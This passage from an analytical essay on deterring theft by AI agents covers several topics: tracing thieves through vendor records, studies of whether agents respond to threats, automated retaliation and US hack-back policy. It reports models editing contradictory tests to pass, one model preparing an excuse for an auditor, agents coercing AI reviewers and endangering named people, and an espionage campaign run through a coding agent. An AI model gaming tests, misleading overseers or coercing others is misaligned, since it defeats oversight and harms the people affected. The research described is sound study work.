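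A match can point to the wrong person even when the search works perfectly. The matched account may be stolen, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack used other people's credentials. A thief that runs its own model could also forward the marked text to an innocent customer's agent, whose account would then be the only match in any vendor's log. Chocron and colleagues recommend that vendors review each match through their abuse or legal procedures before acting on it.

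Hugging Face's attackers were active for two days after they entered and were reading its servers' responses, so a random code planted in one of those responses could have appeared in OpenAI's records the same day. But to find it, Hugging Face would have had to ask a company it did not yet suspect, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal research as well as its customers' sessions. Chocron and colleagues note that no standard channel for such a request existed.

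### What a vendor can find on its own

A vendor can sometimes detect an attack without the victim alerting it. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on hackers who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts and notified affected organisations.

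Each of the campaign's roughly thirty targets could at best have seen its own intrusion, but Anthropic could see that the same operation was behind all of them. A vendor could also link many small thefts that nobody would investigate separately. It loses some of that advantage when an attacker divides the work between vendors. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against several Mexican government bodies, so neither vendor had the whole record.

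Anthropic went further than naming accounts and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Its report included little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check this, so the public has to trust the company's judgement.

Vendors have mixed incentives to look for intrusions by AI agents, because catching a criminal customer protects their reputation but finding that their own agents broke into a government portal damages it. The Medicare and RubyGems cases suggest that victims should not count on the vendor to discover an intrusion quickly.

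### Identifiers for agents

Services could ask agents to identify themselves beforehand, instead of searching for the operator after an attack. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up relevant information, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact after an incident. It would be useful for punishment only if a trusted organisation had checked who was behind it. Names in the public registries are not enough, because anyone can obtain them in bulk.

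South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend the standards that let people log in to one website through another. An agent would carry credentials showing which person it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. If the agent exceeded its permission, the service could refuse the action and would have a record of who had delegated the task.

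A narrower approach is to sign web requests. An automated visitor adds a cryptographic signature to each request, and the website checks it against a public key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a working group on this, and OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025. The signature proves which company's service sent the request, but it does not identify the customer. A victim would know which vendor to ask, but would still need that vendor to search its records to find the customer.

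A thief can leave the identifier out. Identifiers help against theft mainly if services refuse valuable transactions to agents without one, but that gives thieves a reason to steal or borrow someone else's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's valid credentials. If those credentials had served as proof of identity, they would have implicated their owners. Better identification can also weaken deterrence if it makes several suspects harder to tell apart, as in the model of imperfect attribution.

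Identifiers also reduce the privacy of honest operators. If every agent showed a permanent identifier to every website, the websites could combine their records and track its operator's activity across all of them. Chocron and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this, so it does not require ordinary operators to register or disclose who they are. A system could also give agents a different identifier for each service and let only an authorised investigator link them, but whoever kept the list of links would be a valuable target for thieves.

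## Do AI agents punish, and do threats deter them?

Even when a victim can trace a theft, the threat of retaliation works only if the thief's side weighs the threatened loss before stealing and the victim's side strikes back afterwards. An AI agent that never retaliates might still avoid stealing because it expects punishment, and one that retaliates readily might ignore every threat against itself. An agent's own response to threats matters most when the agent, rather than its operator, decides whether to steal. Researchers have come close to testing this with agents that cheat at programming, post offensive content for profit, threaten one another and play games for points.

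### Warnings that someone will check

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested whether agents cheat less when they expect someone to check their work. The agents wrote small programs. Each of the 20 tasks came with a description of what the program should do and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the description. In one task, the program had to recognise phrases that read the same backwards, ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agents to follow the description and not to change the tests, but also said they would accept a task when all the tests passed. An honest agent therefore had to fail one test. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote its program to pass the faulty one.

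Five models did every task at three levels of pressure, with and without a notice that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards, for a total of 600 preregistered runs. The odds of cheating (runs with cheating divided by runs without) were about 40% lower with the notice, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.093). The researchers later ran two more models, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, in the same way.

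| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 41 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 57 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The Claude models never cheated, so the notice could not reduce their cheating. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97 per cent of runs without the notice and 75 per cent with it, and Kimi K3 had an even larger drop. The other three models' cheating rates hardly changed. Ozer and Nti had not planned these comparisons between models and did not correct them for multiple testing, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a drop as large as Kimi K3's.

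The notice did affect DeepSeek's and Qwen's reasoning. When DeepSeek cheated, it considered the risk of detection in 18 per cent of runs without the notice and 53 per cent with it. For Qwen the share rose from 17 to 62 per cent. In one run Qwen edited the faulty test and used the warning to prepare an excuse, reasoning that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary".

The reasons models gave for behaving well were a poor guide to what would restrain them. In a separate part of the study, Ozer and Nti told models to imagine having human impulses and asked what they would do when tempted to take an improper shortcut. GPT-5.6 refused all 100 times, giving moral reasons in 88 cases and never citing the fear of getting caught. Qwen based 36 of its refusals mainly on that fear, and DeepSeek 17. Yet only GPT-5.6 cheated less when it expected an auditor.

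The notice made detection seem more likely but did not mention a penalty, so the experiment cannot show how the agents would respond to a threatened loss of a given size. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 may not have been responding to a possible loss at all, since the notice could also have suggested that their employer cared about the rules.

A further test makes this second explanation more plausible. The researchers removed the notice and added an instruction that the description took priority over any test that contradicted it. None of the seven models then cheated in any of the 280 runs, including those that had ignored the auditor. In the matching earlier runs, the five models that cheated had done so 88 per cent of the time. Much of the cheating was therefore a response to conflicting instructions. A similarly clear rule may stop an honest operator's agent from stealing by mistake, but an operator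 who wants the theft won't supply one.

### Raising the chance of a penalty

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which misconduct carried a definite penalty. AI agents earned points by choosing memes about real events and posting them to online communities. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked disabled people or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. The instructions warned that harmful memes might lead to removal.

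Suppose a harmful meme and a harmless one would each earn 600 points if they stayed up, but the harmful one would lose 400 points instead if it were removed. At the market's usual removal rate of 30 per cent, the harmful meme is worth 300 points on average, half as much as the harmless one. At a rate of 50 per cent, it is worth 100.

When Sakib and colleagues raised the removal rate from 30 to 50 per cent and told the agents so, the share of harmful choices rose from 30.3 to 36.4 per cent in neutral conditions, and from 40.4 to 42.6 per cent when the agents were under pressure to survive in the market. Both rises could be due to chance, but given the margins of error, a fall of more than about three percentage points is unlikely.

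The agents did not know in advance how popular each meme would be, so they may have expected harmful ones to earn far more. With these payoffs and a 30 per cent removal rate, a harmful meme pays more on average only if it would earn more than twice as much as the harmless one when left up. At 50 per cent, it would have to earn more than six times as much. Agents that weighed the risk should therefore have switched to harmless memes unless they believed harmful ones were vastly more popular. It seems more likely that most did not weigh the risk carefully.

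Risk did have some effect, however. In a separate test with four models, the researchers lowered the stated removal rate to 20 per cent. The models then chose harmful memes 8 to 17 percentage points more often under pressure to survive, but about as often as before in normal conditions.

Sakib and colleagues also report that agents chose a harmful meme in 63.3 per cent of rounds after a removal, compared with 34.5 per cent after a clean round. They conclude that punishment fails to deter. But agents that often post harmful memes also suffer more removals, which would produce a similar gap even if punishment had no effect. For example, if 30 per cent of harmful memes are removed, an agent that always has a 90 per cent chance of choosing one suffers about 27 removals in 100 rounds, and an agent with a 20 per cent chance suffers about 6. Across both agents, harmful choices then make up 77 per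 cent of the rounds after a removal and 51 per cent of the others, even though neither agent reacted to the removals. The test with the higher removal rate is better evidence because the researchers changed the risk themselves.

One threat did change the agents' behaviour, but for the worse. When the researchers told three models that they would drop out of the market unless they reached a points target, harmful choices rose from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent, even though the wording was calm. Threatening language without such a rule had no clear effect. In Ozer and Nti's programming tasks, a threat of shutdown made no difference either, but repeated criticism for failing raised cheating from 68 to 86 per cent among the three registered models that cheated. Pressure from an operator could therefore weaken a victim's threat. An agent that expects its operator to replace it unless it makes enough money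 may respond more to that than to a possible penalty for theft.

### Giving in to another agent's threats

The auditor and the moderators were part of the agents' surroundings, whereas *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied threats that one agent makes to another. In three of its settings, an agent asked a reviewer, also an AI agent, to approve something the reviewer should have rejected, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the requesting agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or expose a named person to financial or reputational harm. The reviewer saw the consequences in system alerts, so it had reason to take the threats seriously.

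| Instruction to the requesting agent | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in approvals, runs in which the agent did as told |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 17.7 points |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points |

Coercion had the smallest effect, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to attempt it in 95 per cent of its runs. Even the 15-point rise probably overstates the threats' effect, since agents nearly always argued their case as well and often lied. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened a reviewer and Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 per cent of its runs, yet both won approval 18 per cent of the time.

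The reviewers' messages also suggest that the threats didn't sway them. They never gave a threat as their reason for approving a request. When they rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80 per cent of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. Smith and colleagues point out that a reviewer might still have given in to a threat and cited the arguments to save face.

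Threats had more effect when two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The threatening agent got its preferred time in 53.5 per cent of negotiations, compared with 2.7 per cent when both sides negotiated fairly. But 44.7 per cent ended with no meeting, mostly because Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the other party, refused to concede. Unlike the reviewers, who had a written policy to apply, the negotiators were free to concede. A thieving agent has no such policy either, so the negotiations may be a better guide to how it would respond to threats.

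In both settings the threat was meant to make the other agent do something. Schelling called this compellence, and thought it usually harder than deterrence because the target has to give in visibly. An agent that decides not to steal doesn't have to admit that a threat influenced it. Threats might therefore deter theft better than they win approvals, but Smith and colleagues did not test that.

An AI agent may give in to a threat without assessing what it stands to lose. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios in which someone demands a concession and threatens harm if refused. They also wrote versions with pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to the pointless threats as much as to the harmful ones.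 The researchers suggest that models may treat any threat as harmful because people seldom make pointless threats in the text the models learn from.

The models named in the study, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far behind current ones, and newer models may tell the threats apart. If they don't, an agent that gives in to anything phrased as a threat would be easy to deter, but a thief could also take its money with a pointless threat, such as threatening to bake pizzas. A good test of deterrence would therefore include a pointless threat for comparison. If agents also stole less after that threat, the size of the threatened loss could not explain their restraint.

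Instructions also made a large difference. Some models at first seemed never to give in to threats, so Oesterheld and colleagues changed the prompt to get more varied behaviour. They also had to tell models explicitly not to give in to pointless threats. An operator that wants its agent to steal could likewise tell it to ignore threats, and deterrence would then depend on what the operator fears.

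### Threats in the middle of a crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 nuclear actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use.

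These percentages describe only what happened after one side had taken a nuclear step, so they do not measure how often fear of retaliation kept a side from taking one. Suppose a threat of punishment deters 90 out of 100 would-be thieves. The ten who steal anyway are probably the most determined, and perhaps only two of them stop after the victim retaliates. Counting only responses to retaliation would give a success rate of 20 per cent, even though the threat had prevented 90 of the 100 thefts.

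The design of the games also favoured escalation. They began in a crisis, and in some scenarios a leader's instructions included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. Both sides always had nuclear weapons, so the games cannot show how much more fighting would have occurred without the fear of a nuclear response.

The games are more informative about deadlines. Payne scored actions on a scale where tactical nuclear use began at 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. GPT-5.2's highest score in a typical game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern resembles the last-second collapse of cooperation in Friedman and Oprea's experiment.

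### Will the victim's agent strike back?

Payne's games also illustrate what can happen to a player that others expect not to retaliate. In the four games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents believed it, pressed their advantage and won all four, although GPT-5.2's side had more nuclear power. Payne concludes that its credibility invited aggression because opponents trusted it to hold back. Four games are very few, but they suggest that thieves who can find out which model guards an account may choose victims whose agents never retaliate.

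Models differ widely in their willingness to threaten. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every review where the researchers told them to coerce, and used a tool that put a named person at greater risk in 64 to 91 per cent of those reviews. The Claude models hardly ever threatened anyone. Across the reviews and the scheduling negotiations, Opus 4.6 made threats in about 0.8 per cent of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 in about 0.2 per cent.

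But the researchers had asked these agents to bully someone into accepting a bad proposal. An agent that refuses might still punish a thief by freezing its deposit, reporting it to a marketplace or ending trade with it. The results are therefore better evidence of whether agents will coerce others for improper ends than of whether they will punish theft.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave agents a reason to punish without telling them to. Four agents each received 20 points a round for ten rounds and decided how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool returned 0.4 points to each of the four. An agent that contributed all 20 points therefore created 32 for the group but got back only 8, so it did better by keeping its points and sharing in what the others contributed. In one version, agents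 could spend points to punish one another after each round, and each point spent removed three from the target. The other three agents could therefore spend four points between them to cancel the 12 points that a free rider gained by contributing nothing.

In a well-known experiment with people, the option to punish raised contributions. Among the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, it lowered final-round contributions in four, by as much as 53 per cent of the 20 points. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

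The typical model spent 2.5 points on punishment per agent per round. At that rate, a group of four spends 10 points and destroys another 30 every round, losing half of the 80 points it receives. In most of the models, agents did not free ride much. Without punishment, only one of eleven models contributed less by the end than at the start, and seven contributed more. If agents punished contributors along with free riders, contributing would no longer have protected an agent from punishment.

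Some of the models were just as indiscriminate in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer, because the responder gives up points to make the proposer lose more. When Bin Tareaf presented responders with offers from 10 to 50 points, Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly all of them, even equal splits, which gives a proposer no reason to be generous.

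Other models failed to reject offers even when rejecting would have earned them more points. In another version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have turned down anything less. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason, used the right cutoff. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

All twelve were small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Bin Tareaf ran them on a single consumer graphics card. The leading models may punish much more sensibly. The small models' behaviour also depended heavily on the details of the set-up. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, so it would be unwise to call any of these models vengeful or forgiving in general. But thieves who don't want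 a vendor to trace them have to run open-weight models themselves. The best of these are far more capable than the ones Bin Tareaf tested, and experiments on them would be better evidence of how such thieves' agents would behave.

### Programs that learned to retaliate

Much simpler programs have learned to punish effectively. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market. They tried different prices and kept updating their estimates of each price's long-term profit, given what everyone had charged in the previous round. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they were charging well above the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

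To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other responded by cutting its price, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. The program that undercut first nearly always lost more in this short price war than it had gained. When the researchers had the programs give less weight to future profits, prices fell, as they should if the prospect of later losses was keeping them high.

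The pricing programs therefore punished undercutting and responded to the prospect of punishment, but the conditions made both easier. Each program saw every price and had only one rival, so it could not blame the wrong party. Undercutting brought one round's extra profit, whereas a theft can take everything at once. The programs had a very long time to learn from experience what undercutting would cost them. An agent that steals once and disappears never gets that experience, so it would have to understand the threat in advance to be deterred.

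Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put similar learning programs into a simulated financial market. Each program saw the market price but not the others' orders, and random trades by other investors also moved the price. When there were few random trades, the programs learned to trade cautiously, which kept their joint profits high. If the price moved as though one of them had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while as punishment, then returned to trading cautiously. When more random trades made the price a less reliable sign of the others' orders, the punishment disappeared but profits stayed high.

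When random trades moved the price a lot, the programs no longer punished in this way, which fits the theory that noisy information undermines punishment. Yet they still traded cautiously and earned more than competition would allow, because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that traded aggressively sometimes lost money through bad luck. It then treated aggressive trading as unprofitable and rarely tried it again, so it never corrected the error. Because all the programs learned the same way, they all became too cautious.

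Agents might likewise refrain from stealing from one another because of how they learned, even if nobody would punish them. A low rate of theft in a market is therefore weak evidence that threats deter theft, and a new agent that learned differently could start stealing without retaliation. To distinguish the two situations, researchers would have to make one agent depart from the usual behavior and watch how the others respond, as Calvano and colleagues did.

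## What happens when retaliation is automatic?

An operator that doubts whether its agent will retaliate can replace the agent's judgement with a fixed rule. As soon as a monitor reports a theft, a program could seize the thief's deposit, cut off its access or attack its systems.

### The case for a programmed reply

A victim may let a thief go because striking back would only add to its losses. A program that the victim can't switch off retaliates anyway. Thieves can read the program if it runs as a smart contract on a public blockchain, so they don't have to guess how determined the victim is. The victim gains by giving up a choice, as Schelling's army does when it burns the bridge behind it.

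Speed helps most against short-lived agents, like the one-day agent in the earlier example, which would probably be gone before a slower punishment arrived. A fixed rule also avoids relying on a model's tendencies, which varied widely in Bin Tareaf's games. Baliga and colleagues found that commitment strengthens deterrence, which supports programming the retaliation in advance, provided the program ignores ambiguous evidence.

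### When thefts are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose a marketplace handles a million interactions a day, of which 10 are thefts. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of thefts and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of honest interactions. The monitor therefore raises about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones each day. If a program retaliates after every alarm, only about 1 per cent of its retaliations are responses to real thefts.

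| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of retaliation that answers a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

The threat still deters, because stealing raises an agent's chance of punishment in that interaction from 0.1 to 99 per cent. But if each act of retaliation costs its target 100, the false alarms destroy 100,000 a day. If a theft also costs its victim 100, the program is worth having only if it prevents about 1,000 thefts a day. An honest agent with 1,000 interactions a day would be punished by mistake about once a day. If the punishment were permanent exclusion, that agent would probably be gone within three days.

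Successful deterrence increases the share of reprisals that hit innocent agents. If the threat of retaliation cuts thefts from 10 a day to one, the number of false alarms hardly changes, so only about one reprisal in 1,000 hits a thief.

The marketplace could require alarms from two monitors before it retaliates. If both had the original error rates and their errors were independent, together they would still catch 98 per cent of thefts and raise only about one false alarm a day. But real monitors may rely on the same faulty log, and anyone staging a false flag would try to fool both.

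Schelling described the underlying trade-off in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, a stricter test to prevent one usually causes more of the other.

### How one mistake echoes

False alarms do more damage when the target also retaliates automatically. Under tit-for-tat, a well-known rule for repeated dealings, an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Suppose agents A and B both follow this rule, and in round 2 B's monitor misclassifies A's honest payment as a raid.

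| Round | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates, but B's monitor reports a raid | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Raids, in reply to round 2 |
| 4 | Raids, in reply to round 3 | Cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates | Raids, in reply to round 4 |
| 6 | Raids, in reply to round 5 | Cooperates |

The two agents take turns raiding each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. With the payoffs from Friedman and Resnick's game, where a lone cheat earns 2 and its victim loses 1, the feud cuts each agent's average income from 1 to 0.5 a round. A further mistake can restore peace or make both agents raid at once, which earns them nothing.

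If the monitors miss raids as often as they report false ones, then in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves. The average is then 0.5, however rare the mistakes are. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Better monitors only delay the first mistake, and at machine speed the delay is short. If each agent misreads one move in 10,000 and they interact 100 times a second, the first mistake comes after about 50 seconds on average.

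Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity, so that an agent lets some apparent raids pass. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied such a rule, generous tit-for-tat, which Frozen Evolution's *Generous Tit for Tat* describes as more successful in an unpredictable world. If both agents forgive a third of apparent raids, a mistake leads to two reprisals on average. With one misread move in 1,000, the pair then loses about 0.2 per cent of what it could earn, compared with half under the strict rule. Generosity seems to help people too. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise reduced cooperation with a strict tit-for-tat partner and that generosity could offset the damage.

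An agent can forgive only so much before others exploit it. In this game, if an agent forgives a third of raids, a partner that always raids it earns two thirds of a point a round, less than it would earn by cooperating. If the agent forgives more than half, the partner earns more by raiding. The limit would fall to a quarter if a lone raid earned 2.5 points instead of 2, and at 3 points any forgiveness would make an occasional raid profitable.

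Forgiveness therefore suits small, repeated quarrels. Against an agent that empties an account and disappears, it only reduces the chance of punishment. In the earlier example, forgiving a third of thefts would lower that chance from 36 to 24 per cent. The loss needed to deter a raid worth 100 would then rise from 278 to 417.

An agent that knows it raided by mistake can also end a feud by apologizing, which means accepting the reprisal without retaliating. Both agents then go back to cooperating. That wouldn't help in the table, because A did nothing wrong and can't tell why B raided it.

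### Punishing for a fixed time

Agents can also limit how long a punishment lasts. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members, like the firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, see only a noisy market price. When the price falls below a set level, all members stop cooperating for a fixed number of periods and then resume.

Suppose an agent earns 1 a round while its group cooperates, 2 in a round when it cheats, and nothing while the group is punishing. An alarm triggers the punishment, and it goes off after 1 per cent of honest rounds and 51 per cent of rounds in which someone cheats. Cheating gains the agent 1 and raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, so to deter cheating, each punishment must make the agent lose at least 2. Two rounds of punishment fall just short, because the agent would have lost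 a little of that income to false alarms anyway. Three rounds are enough, and the group spends about 3 per cent of its time on punishment. If the alarm went off after 10 per cent of honest rounds and 60 per cent of dishonest ones, three rounds would still be enough, but punishment would take up 23 per cent of the time.

Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every punishment follows a false alarm. The members would all prefer to skip the punishment, but if they did, cheating would be safe. A program has an advantage here because the members can't negotiate their way out of a punishment they all know is undeserved.

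### Striking first out of fear

A victim can retaliate only if it still has the means. A raid that steals an agent's signing keys or wipes its server might take away its ability to retaliate along with its money, which gives both sides a reason to attack first.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined how each side's fear can add to the other's. He imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both may want only for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, perhaps out of the same fear.

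Suppose two agents each keep 100 if neither attacks. An agent that strikes first destroys the other's means of reply and ends with 80, because attacking uses up 20, while its victim ends with nothing. If both try to strike first, each has an even chance of succeeding and expects 40. Neither agent gains by attacking if it is sure the other won't, but it does better by striking if it thinks the probability that the other will strike is above one third.

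Fear can then build on itself. Suppose 10 per cent of agents strike regardless, another 15 per cent strike if they put the risk of attack at 10 per cent or more, and another 20 per cent strike if they put it at 25 per cent or more. An agent that counts only the first group expects a 10 per cent risk. But if agents take each other's fear into account, the second group strikes too, which raises the risk to 25 per cent and makes the third group strike. The risk is then 45 per cent, which is high enough to make the agents in the previous example strike as well.

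The incentive to strike first disappears if an agent can still retaliate after being attacked. Suppose retaliation leaves a striker with only 20, whatever the other side does, and an agent that waits still has 30 after an attack. Waiting is then better however likely an attack seems. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for nuclear forces that could survive an attack, and argued that they would also reduce the danger from accidents, false alarms and mischief. An agent could leave the power to retaliate with a marketplace or on a separate server that a raider can't reach, which would give it time to check an alarm. An agent that keeps everything in one place has to retaliate at the first sign of a raid, when it is most likely to be wrong.

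### Escalation that nobody intended

Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that automated forces might set off a "flash war". He compared this to flash crashes in financial markets, such as the one in 2010. Exchanges now use circuit breakers to suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no such safeguard. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre added that competition pushes each side towards faster decisions, even if they are worse. His interviewer, Rodriguez, asked whether an AI system would have shown the judgement of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a warning of American missiles as false.

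If one company runs a marketplace for AI agents and can pause every transfer, it can intervene much as an exchange does when it halts trading. Agents that deal directly with one another across several blockchains have no such company to step in.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) examines the military version of the problem through a wargame set in a future East Asia. China, the United States and American allies had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. According to an account of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, the Chinese side left many decisions to machines but kept people aboard its vessels. The American and Japanese sides mostly let people decide and put machines at risk.

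In the wargame, China followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at both countries' fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China then declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

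RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to reduce tension. Players in the game also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, but this didn't always work. When American and Japanese ships set their missile defences to run fully on their own during an exercise, China just watched.

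RAND considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack. The American and Japanese sides fought this way, but doing so left China to decide when to escalate.

A single game with one group of players is weak evidence. In the foundation's account, confusion about China's aims and the perception that attacking unmanned craft has minor consequences seem to matter at least as much as speed. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from early 2023 in which the level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. But those games tested how people handle uncertainty about a rival's AI, not what happens when no person approves the replies.

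### Should companies strike back at hackers?

American companies may block an attacker on their own networks, but the law has long barred them from breaking into the attacker's computers in return, a practice known as hacking back. Matt Pearl, who directs a technology programme at the US think tank CSIS, argues in *Back & Forth 4* that the government should allow it under licence. Attackers can strike across borders at little cost and are often protected by a state, and in his view the police have never come close to dealing with the harm. He would accredit security firms that had shown they could attribute attacks correctly, and require them to hold money or insurance to compensate any third parties they harmed. He answers the objection that reprisals might escalate by arguing that they might just as easily deter, and that the government could reverse the policy if they didn't.

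Alexander Klimburg takes the opposing side in the same exchange. He points out that the server controlling a network of hijacked computers is itself a hijacked machine, so a counter-attack on it hits another victim. A company that recovered its stolen files there might also find a competitor's secrets. The evidence available to private firms is often circumstantial, and false flags happen. A foreign government could treat a licensed company's attack as an act of the United States. Klimburg prefers police-led operations with private help, such as the FBI's infiltration of the Hive ransomware group in 2023, which recovered keys for unlocking victims' files.

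Pearl's insurance requirement would compensate an innocent third party after a mistake, but it wouldn't stop that party's own program from striking back within seconds. In *Partners or Provocateurs?*, Seymour and Wales (2025) endorsed neither policy and left open the question of who pays for harm to innocent parties.

In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships raid an enemy's trade. Lee wanted participants to split the profits with the government, according to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026). The bill had made no progress when President Trump chose a more restrained approach on 12 August. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems, but only under federal control, and officials must approve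 every operation in writing. A company that finds it is operating outside the approved limits, for example on an American's computer, must stop and report it.

The government may also require each company to post at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Unlike Pearl's proposal, the memorandum doesn't reserve that money for innocent victims.

In *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026), the security entrepreneur Chris Wysopal called the policy "not exactly 'hack back'" but a major expansion of the private sector's role. Nick Carr of Microsoft's threat intelligence team worried most about attribution, because few organisations can repeatedly identify criminal hackers correctly and people are often wrong about important incidents. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik warned that attacks on criminals might damage systems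 linked to a state and start a conflict between governments.

The memorandum makes that mistake easier to make, because it tells officials to assume a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Nikita Shah and Emily Harding, who broadly favour the programme in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, note that criminals and states increasingly overlap. Sorting out the connection could take months, and the chance to act might pass in that time. They suggest starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

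The programme may also struggle to attract companies. Hardy points out that it offers them no clear payment and relies on a reading of the computer crime law that no court has tested. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that in October the administration was preparing to appoint leaders for it, but had still not decided how to pay or protect participating firms. Even if companies do join, written approval is too slow to catch a thief that operates at machine speed. The White House has accepted that delay in return for a chance to notice mistakes.

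### When an automatic reply is defensible

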